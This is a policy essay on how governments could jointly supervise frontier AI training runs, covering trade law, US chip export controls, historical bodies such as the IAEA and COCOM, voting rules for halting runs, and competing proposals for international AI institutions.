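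Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, so members seldom had to use its bans on trade with non-members. The threat of those bans was only one of the reasons countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies had found substitutes for CFCs.

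AI has no substitute that would let a country give up frontier training without losing much, so a country's gain from staying outside an agreement would probably be larger. A fund would still help, because many governments lack the staff to supervise a data centre and would find paid inspectors and shared testing equipment more useful than a threat.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban imports or exports, or treat one member's goods worse than another's. They can make exceptions, including for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but those measures must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. Rules on services, which would cover most cloud computing, contain a similar exception.

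In the closest case, the United States barred shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the method, because American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants, and had demanded nearly identical rules everywhere. The United States then offered negotiations and agreed to certify programmes that were different but comparably effective. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

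A ban on uncertified AI would have a reasonable chance of surviving a WTO challenge if governments published the criteria, applied them equally, accepted other countries' equivalent rules and tried to negotiate first. They would also need evidence that the ban reduced a real danger. That evidence is harder to provide for AI than it was in the dispute over the US shrimp import ban, where the danger was sea turtles drowning in shrimp nets.

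Governments can also rely on an exception for essential security interests. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims, but the United States maintains that each country decides for itself. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in 2022. However, the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a country that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. Trade law can therefore help governments design fair measures, but they cannot rely on it to stop unfair ones.

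### The American chip rule of January 2025

The United States came closest to a worldwide system of conditional access with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with many exceptions, and also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.

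The rule divided countries into three groups (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). Eighteen allies had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo had no access. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each faced a limit on total computing power.

A company from the middle group of countries could obtain more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country if it qualified as a "national validated end user". To qualify, it had to show that it followed American export rules and reconsider its business with arms-embargoed countries. Large American and allied companies could get a broader authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department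 Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the aim as "secure ecosystems" for the responsible spread of AI, where security meant protecting chips and weights from theft, diversion and military use. None of the conditions in these summaries required companies to test models for dangerous abilities or tell a regulator about training runs. But the system would have suited such conditions well, since companies already had to meet standards to receive more chips.

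Companies had 120 days to comply with the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, shortly before that period ended. It also warned that a foreign company could face American trade restrictions for training a model on behalf of a Chinese firm, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) noted that the bureau announced no replacement. Nobody therefore knows whether the offer of extra chips would have changed how countries in the middle group behaved.

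### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies" on other suppliers and not to isolate any country, according to VOA. The EU joined in June 2026.

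On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. The ten did not include any of the six states that had signed the Paris call for AI safety six days earlier.

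The declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full, names two things that the signatories want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies.** These include the goods, software, materials and knowledge needed for AI supply chains, if theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure.** This covers ports, transport, communications, energy and digital platforms, if their disruption or hostile control would cause significant harm.

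The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "testing", "training" or "model". It mentions the "misuse" of sensitive technologies, which could include misuse of an AI model, but sets out no duty to prevent it. The signatories also reaffirm cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" against undue access to these technologies. That could help catch chip smugglers, but each country still sets its own policies.

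The declaration promises working groups without naming their subjects. The State Department's introduction proposes five: policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience. The security group could address the theft of model weights or attacks by AI agents. A safety agreement could come from that group, especially since three of the four hosts in the earlier example have signed the declaration. But the declaration is a non-binding political statement that provides no money, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* pointed out, and nobody would lose access to chips for ignoring it.

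### The November rule on overseas data centres

On the same day, the Commerce Department announced a much firmer measure, a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot lawfully buy. The rule has been in force since 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

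The rule has three main parts, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026):

1. **Rented computing.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country.
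2. **Five destinations.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements.
3. **Chip design.** Manufacturers face stricter checks before they make advanced chips for designers in certain countries.

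It also formally withdraws the 2025 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the bureau's summary does not mention it.

A data centre exceeds the limit in the first part when the chips it provides to such customers have more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

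The limit depends only on who the customer is. Under this part of the rule, a data centre in Japan would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company training a weather model, but not to rent 25,000 to an American company training a model that could plan cyber attacks. The rule's stated concern is that restricted countries could train models for weapons, cyber attacks and espionage. None of the duties that the bureau or the law firms describe requires anyone to test a model, report an accident or make training safer.

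Legislators could still borrow several of its methods for safety rules:

- **Linked sites count together.** A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting the computing among connected data centres. A similar provision would catch the American developer that divided its run among four countries.
- **Silence counts against the customer.** If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.
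- **Later changes count.** A data centre that switches to restricted customers after it receives the chips needs a licence for that too. Those already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.
- **Governments face consequences.** Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would cover much of what a safety inspector would want to know. The timing does not prove that American pressure prompted the requirement.

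The bureau decides licences case by case, so it might ask a large data centre to register its chips, report runs above 10^26 FLOP to a regulator and admit inspectors, though it has not said it will. Its authority over rented computing is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export, and that it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it clearer powers. A data centre that lost its licence over a safety condition would have good reason to sue the bureau.

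### Substitute chips and smuggling

The threat to withhold chips weakens as the target learns to make its own. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build up a domestic supply. He also thought China was “probably many years behind”, according to The Straits Times. His estimate deserves some caution because he was defending his government's policy, but the small number of orders suggests that China would already give up some American chips to become independent.

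China loses less from being cut off from foreign chips when it can make its own, so the threat would deter it only if the penalty were more certain. Suppliers could sell China more chips to keep it dependent, but those chips would also strengthen its developers. The public terms of the H200 sales include no promise about safe training. Offering chips in return for incident reports or joint tests would have been worth trying, because such an offer will probably become less attractive to China each year.

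Smuggling lowers the chance of detection. The Montreal Protocol faced the same problem in the mid-1990s, when smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, many of them through Miami. AI chips are worth far more for their size than CFCs. Renting chips is even harder to police than smuggling, because no goods cross a border when a foreign customer logs in. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, three gigawatts would power about 2.3 million of them.

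A chip registry and checks on customers would make both harder. They would not have to catch everyone, because a few hundred smuggled chips would be little use for a frontier training run, while 32,000 would leave many more traces in shipping records, electricity bills and bank accounts.

### Resentment and commercial advantage

Countries that resent a system will look for ways out of it. The 2025 rule put Poland, a NATO ally, in the middle group. In November 2026, EU countries objected to the San Francisco Declaration's vague definitions, its references to superintelligence and its possible effect on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive groups.

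Cooperation did not protect America's partners from the November rule either. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November and was on the list of risky destinations the same day. Israel also signed, but its chip designers cannot qualify for one of the main exemptions from the new checks, according to Holland & Knight. Governments have little reason to make burdensome promises about AI safety if they get the same treatment whether or not they cooperate.

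Another problem is that the exemption for American companies gives them a commercial advantage. A Singaporean cloud company has to wait for a licence to import chips, while an American competitor in Singapore does not. There may be a security reason for this, since American officials can investigate an American company more easily, but Singapore could fairly suspect that the commercial advantage was part of the purpose.

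American politicians have been open about wanting that advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). When the administration dropped the 2025 rule, Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that its replacement looked likely to become part of tariff negotiations. In December 2025, President Trump said that the United States would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China.

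If a government can get a restriction lifted by offering a trade concession, it has no need to supervise its developers. Supplier countries that wanted safer training would therefore have to keep safety restrictions separate from trade negotiations. They could publish the safety conditions, apply them to their own companies, and restore access by a fixed date once independent assessors confirmed that a country had met them. For the United States, the hardest step would be imposing such conditions on American developers.

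## Choosing between an American-led and a multilateral supervisor

Governments that can test models, inspect data centres and withhold chips still have to settle who decides when to use those powers. Suppose that on day 60 of the 90-day run in the earlier example, testers find that the unfinished model can break into power stations without help. The developer is American, and its chips are in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Governments could organise the decision to halt the run in three ways:

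- **An American regulator with foreign help.** A federal regulator decides, and the four host countries carry out its requests.
- **A club of allies.** The United States, the hosts and other allies decide together, and each enforces the result at home.
- **A broad international body.** An organisation open to every country, including China, sets the rules and decides or recommends a halt.

Nobody has tried any of these for AI, so the table gives estimates.

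| | American regulator | Club of allies | Broad body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Days, with voting rules agreed in advance | Weeks or longer |
| Expertise | Close to most leading developers | Several experienced testing institutes | Has to recruit from rival countries |
| Reach over leading developers | American firms only | American and other allied firms | American and Chinese firms, if both governments accept it |
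| Protection of secrets | Good for American firms; others must trust Washington | Fairly good | Weakest |
| Legitimacy | Low abroad | Moderate | Highest |
| Chinese participation | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| If the strongest member leaves | The arrangement ends | Survives, but loses most leading developers | Survives with less money and reach |

An American regulator would be fastest because it could give one order to the managers who control all four sites. But the other countries would have no vote on a model that threatened their own power stations, and nobody could overrule a regulator that wanted to protect an American company. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers showed how quickly a partner can lose access when one government makes the decisions.

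A club would give those partners a vote. It could stop this run even if the United States withdrew, because all the chips are in the other members' territory, but it could not stop a run in Texas. Only a broad body has a chance of covering both American and Chinese developers, but its inspectors would include people whom each side suspected of spying.

Losing the strongest member hurts any international body. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder when it gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave. The remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The organisation survived, but an AI supervisor built around one American agency could not survive an American withdrawal.

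### How the nuclear agency reaches a decision

The IAEA's Board of Governors can decide by majority, but its decisions are only weakly linked to any penalty. The board has 35 member countries with one vote each. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22. A simple majority can find that a country has broken its inspection agreement, so no single government can block the finding.

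Inspectors report a suspected violation to the agency's director general, who passes it to the board. If the board agrees, it tells the country to correct the violation and reports the case to the UN Security Council. The board can withdraw the agency's technical help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that these five can shield themselves and their allies.

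The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in April 1993. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. The board can also be slow. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the violations were years old.

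An AI body that relied on the Security Council could not punish the United States or China, because both have a veto. Majority voting is still worth copying, because neither country could block a public finding, and such a finding would give other governments grounds to restrict a model under their own laws.

### How COCOM controlled exports

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) was a much smaller group. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. It grew to 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

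COCOM's members coordinated their export controls without a treaty. Their officials met privately in Paris and agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each government then licensed exports under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed product to a restricted country had to ask the others for an exception, which any one of them could block.

The arrangement lasted 44 years, largely because its members feared the same enemy. But it depended on each government to police its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controls. The sellers had misdescribed the equipment to their licensing authorities. The case became public in 1987, and Congress restricted both companies' trade with the United States the following year.

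The United States found that it could not just give its allies orders. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American export controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and he dropped the measure about five months later. An American AI regulator could expect similar resistance if it asked Britain or Japan to halt a training run without consulting them.

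COCOM closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and lets each member make its own export decisions. Changes to its control lists still need consensus, and Russia has blocked many since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have therefore acted outside the group to adopt matching controls on some chip-making and quantum technology.

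A compute threshold needs frequent revision. If an AI body had Chinese or Russian members and required unanimity, one hostile member could make the threshold useless by blocking updates.

### Who may order a halt

The voting rule for halting a training run affects how many dangerous runs a supervisor stops and how many safe ones it interrupts. Suppose five testing institutes judge every run independently, and each flags 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

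| Votes needed for a halt | Dangerous runs halted | Safe runs halted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Any one | More than 99.9% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity, as COCOM did, would let two-thirds of the dangerous runs continue. Real institutes would do worse than the middle row suggests, because they use similar tests and their governments may pressure them. A majority vote would still be the sensible rule for a long halt.

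A short pause could require less agreement. Any one institute could be allowed to order the 72-hour pause described earlier, which would cost up to $17 million. False alarms would then cost developers an average of about $7 million for each safe run, or 1.4% of the computing bill. Extending the pause would require a majority vote. The developer's home government should not vote on the extension, since it has the most to lose from a delay.

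### Votes, money and appeals

Large countries often ask for votes in proportion to their importance. If votes in an AI body followed each country's share of notable models in 2024, the United States would have 64.5%, China 24.2% and all other countries 11.3%. If decisions required 50% of the votes, the United States could decide alone. Under a two-thirds rule it would need a partner, but it would be the only country able to block a decision alone. At 80%, both the United States and China would have a veto, and the other countries together could not block anything those two agreed on.

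One vote per country would be fairer to small states, but the two leading governments would probably ignore decisions they had opposed. A double majority could address both concerns by requiring, for example, the support of most members and of members that together have at least half of the world's large data centres. To prevent a Wassenaar-style deadlock, changes to the compute threshold recommended by technical staff could take effect unless a majority objected within a month.

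A country that provides much of a supervisor's funding can gain an informal veto over its decisions. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, so its departure would leave a large gap. An AI supervisor could instead charge developers 1% of the computing cost of each large training run. Twenty runs a year at $500 million each would raise $100 million. The supervisor would then depend on the companies it supervised, so governments should set the fee by law and prevent developers from withholding it.

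Developers also need somewhere to appeal. If each host issued its own halt order, four national courts could reach four different results. Club members could agree in advance on one panel of judges that can see secret evidence and must rule within 14 days. Their laws could make the panel's rulings binding on all their regulators.

### Four proposals in comparable terms

Researchers have proposed many international AI institutions, often modeled on the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal, in which the UN would convene an agency and the United States and China would negotiate its first version by 2028. Four other proposals show the range of powers such an institution could have.

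Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency from the existing network of testing institutes. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would pause models when testers judged the risk unacceptable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping work towards AI that greatly exceeds humans at all mental tasks. They belong to MIRI, which estimated how soon inspection methods could be ready. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for a body on containment and incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

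| Proposal | Threshold | Powers | Members | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | About 10^26 FLOP, from national rules, rising over time | Set standards, monitor compliance and later inspect | Probably American allies without China | Voting rules; what to do if a government refuses to halt a run |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Testing institutes would set it | Institutes test during development; governments enforce pauses | Must include the United States and China | What happens when institutes disagree |
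| MIRI's agreement | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22 | Track chips, inspect, restrict research and punish violations | Led by the United States and China, open to all | How to break a deadlock between the two leaders; exactly when to lift the ban |
| Scientists' letter | No compute threshold; covers models capable of cyber attacks | Set containment standards and keep an incident registry | Not specified | Who would enforce the standards |

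#### Belfield's agency

The agency would supervise companies and data centres directly, whereas the certification body that Trager and colleagues propose would assess countries. The agency would begin with joint testing, then turn promises made at AI summits into common standards, and only later check compliance on site. Belfield expects that China would not be a member because of tension between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger over chip controls and American fears of espionage.

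The agency's other task, promoting AI research and access, would attract countries without leading developers. It would also create the same conflict of interest that the Federal Aviation Administration had when it both promoted and regulated air travel.

#### The conditional treaty

Under the treaty, the institutes would choose and revise the compute threshold. They would test models at set intervals during development, with access to the weights or other internal workings. If they concluded that a model was too dangerous, its government would have to make sure that development stopped. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models too.

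This gives the decision to people who know how to test models. But the British and American institutes have no legal power over developers, and China is not in their network. Before the treaty could work, members would need laws that made an institute's findings binding, and a rule for when institutes disagree about whether a training run should continue.

Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold for regulation open, and researchers disagree widely on it, with the proposals they review ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would reach the lowest threshold in 29 days, while about 3,200 of them would need 90 days to reach the highest. A supervisor would have to cover many university laboratories under the lowest threshold, but only a small number of companies under the highest.

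#### MIRI's halt

The example run would use 310 times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some existing models exceed the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A small laboratory could still evade the approval rule, because 16 H100s outside such a facility could pass the lower threshold in about 18 days at 40% utilisation. The same chips would need about five years to reach the level at which training is banned.

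The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes an agreement governed by an Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China. In an emergency, a technical body could change the thresholds immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the Council objected. A country that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its largest groups of chips. Members could respond to violations first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling hardware.

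The plan gives more weight to the problem of non-members than the others do. It estimates that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. But it restricts research and could lead to attacks on data centres, so governments would have to be convinced that superintelligence threatens human survival. It acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet, and suggests starting with measures to build trust and share information.

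#### The scientists' containment body

The scientists ask for much less. They want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the body would eventually publish the reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

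*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter's signatories concede some of the recent break-ins were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, also attributes them mainly to poor engineering. He and the signatories disagree about how dangerous AI may become, but an incident registry would be useful either way, since engineers learn from failures too. This makes the scientists' body the easiest of the four to start. However, it could not stop a training run, and the signatories leave governments to work out a formal system of oversight.

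### What governments want

#### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejects international control of AI and has claimed that a conspiracy is behind the growing calls for regulation, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. His government prefers voluntary promises from companies and direct talks with Beijing, including the planned incident channel. It has not asked other countries to supervise training on its behalf and so is not seeking an American-led system, though foreign governments and researchers might offer one.

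China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organisation sits outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

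The organisation's stated aims are cooperation, development and AI that is safe and fair. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) mentions no power to test models, inspect data centres or halt training. President Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. He also called for humans to keep control of AI and opposed stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The remark about national security clearly refers to American chip controls, which China would probably want to discuss before it let foreign inspectors in.

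WAICO, China's organisation, has more founding members than the September Call for Control had signatories, and Kazakhstan is in both groups. A country that mainly worries about missing out on AI may prefer a training course to a promise of safety tests. An allied club that offered only restrictions could lose such countries to WAICO.

#### The EU and Britain

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the call to explore a new institution and wants to work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and security. But Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Both positions may be sincere, since the EU can share test results without giving up its own powers, but it has little reason to hand decisions to a body with weaker powers than the AI Office.

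Prime Minister Burnham told the UN in September that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to LBC. He intends to make frontier AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but the G20 decides by consensus and has no inspectors. Britain also depends on Washington's goodwill for access to American models, so other members may doubt its neutrality when American interests are at stake.

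#### Canada and other middle powers

Canada wants a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. On 3 December, AI minister Evan Solomon said governments needed to set something up "very quickly" but did not confirm that it would happen, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

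The Financial Stability Board (FSB) may be a poor template for the AI board. Solomon has said the board would evaluate AI models before release, and has spoken of global regulation. The FSB makes recommendations by consensus and relies on national authorities to carry them out. It has influence because those authorities already have power over banks, while most of their AI counterparts have none over developers. A board like the FSB could therefore coordinate regulators but not replace them.

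Canada is in that position. It has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favour of its own computing capacity, narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Karadeglija reported that when reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic plans, including rules for chatbots. Such countries could do more for their proposed board by giving it a national regulator to work with.

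### The case against building an institution now

Some people would leave supervision to national authorities and private auditors for now. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that AI develops faster than international institutions and that private companies control most of the work. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they also argue that governments have had no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Belfield replies that independent tests can produce the evidence governments need to agree. The tests and incidents of 2026 partly support him because they led to two declarations, but they have not changed the US government's position.

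Private auditors could do part of the work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that accredited firms check developers' security and management, while public bodies test models for the most dangerous abilities. Several countries could accept one firm's security audit without creating a new organisation. They would still need a public regulator to act on a bad result, and rules to stop the developer from choosing the most lenient auditor.

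Another danger is that the largest companies will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected when Anthropic's chief executive asked Washington to loosen competition law so that developers could cooperate on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes him warning of a few Silicon Valley firms "trying to pull up the ladder behind them". His company competes with those firms, but the concern is reasonable. It applies most strongly to an American regulator advised by American developers, and a club of several countries would find it easier to hear from those developers' competitors.

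But a host country cannot learn from national rules and private audits that the other three sites are running the same job. Even a small group of regulators could provide that information.

### Starting small and expanding

Successful institutions have often begun with modest tasks. According to Belfield, the IAEA's early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement on full inspections until about 13 years after its founding. The agency now has 178 members. The FSB grew out of a forum that the G7 countries created in 1999. It expanded in 2009, after the financial crisis, to include China and other large economies.

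Cooperation between AI supervisors could begin with the four hosts, the EU and any American body willing to take part. They would exchange incident reports and notices of large training runs, then add joint inspections once their laws allowed it. A group this small could start within months and correct its mistakes before dozens of countries had adopted them.

Starting small has a drawback if the founders design the rules only for themselves. China has little reason to join a club whose rules it did not help write, and it can write its own through WAICO. The founders could publish their admission criteria from the start and let non-members use the parts of the system that reveal few secrets, such as the incident-reporting format and testing methods. If WAICO adopted the same format, the two groups could exchange warnings without merging. The founders should also decide early which decisions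 will require unanimity, because members rarely give up a veto.

### What a promise to an American supervisor is worth now

No US federal body can order a developer to stop training, so a foreign government that promised to enforce such orders would currently have none to enforce. Courts in the country hosting the data centre would also ask which law the developer had broken. The promise could still be useful if the host country gave its own regulator power over data centres and let it act on American evidence.

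If the American testing centre found the dangerous ability on day 60 and the developer refused its request to pause, the centre would have no power under American law to force it to stop. But if the centre could lawfully share its evidence, the four hosts could order their data centres to stop under their own laws. This would work only while the chips were abroad, and it might encourage developers to train in the United States instead. The White House might also object to foreign governments stopping an American company's work.

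The host's law should describe the kind of authority the host will help rather than name the American centre, which might lose its role. A law that took effect only once Congress created a regulator might never apply. A duty to assist "any foreign supervisor that protects confidential information and helps in return" would cover the EU AI Office immediately.

A partner country would be unwise to promise to wait for American approval before testing a model or acting on a danger. It would immediately give up some of its freedom in exchange for help from a regulator that does not exist. It could instead agree to consult Washington for a few days first, while keeping the right to halt the computing on its own territory.
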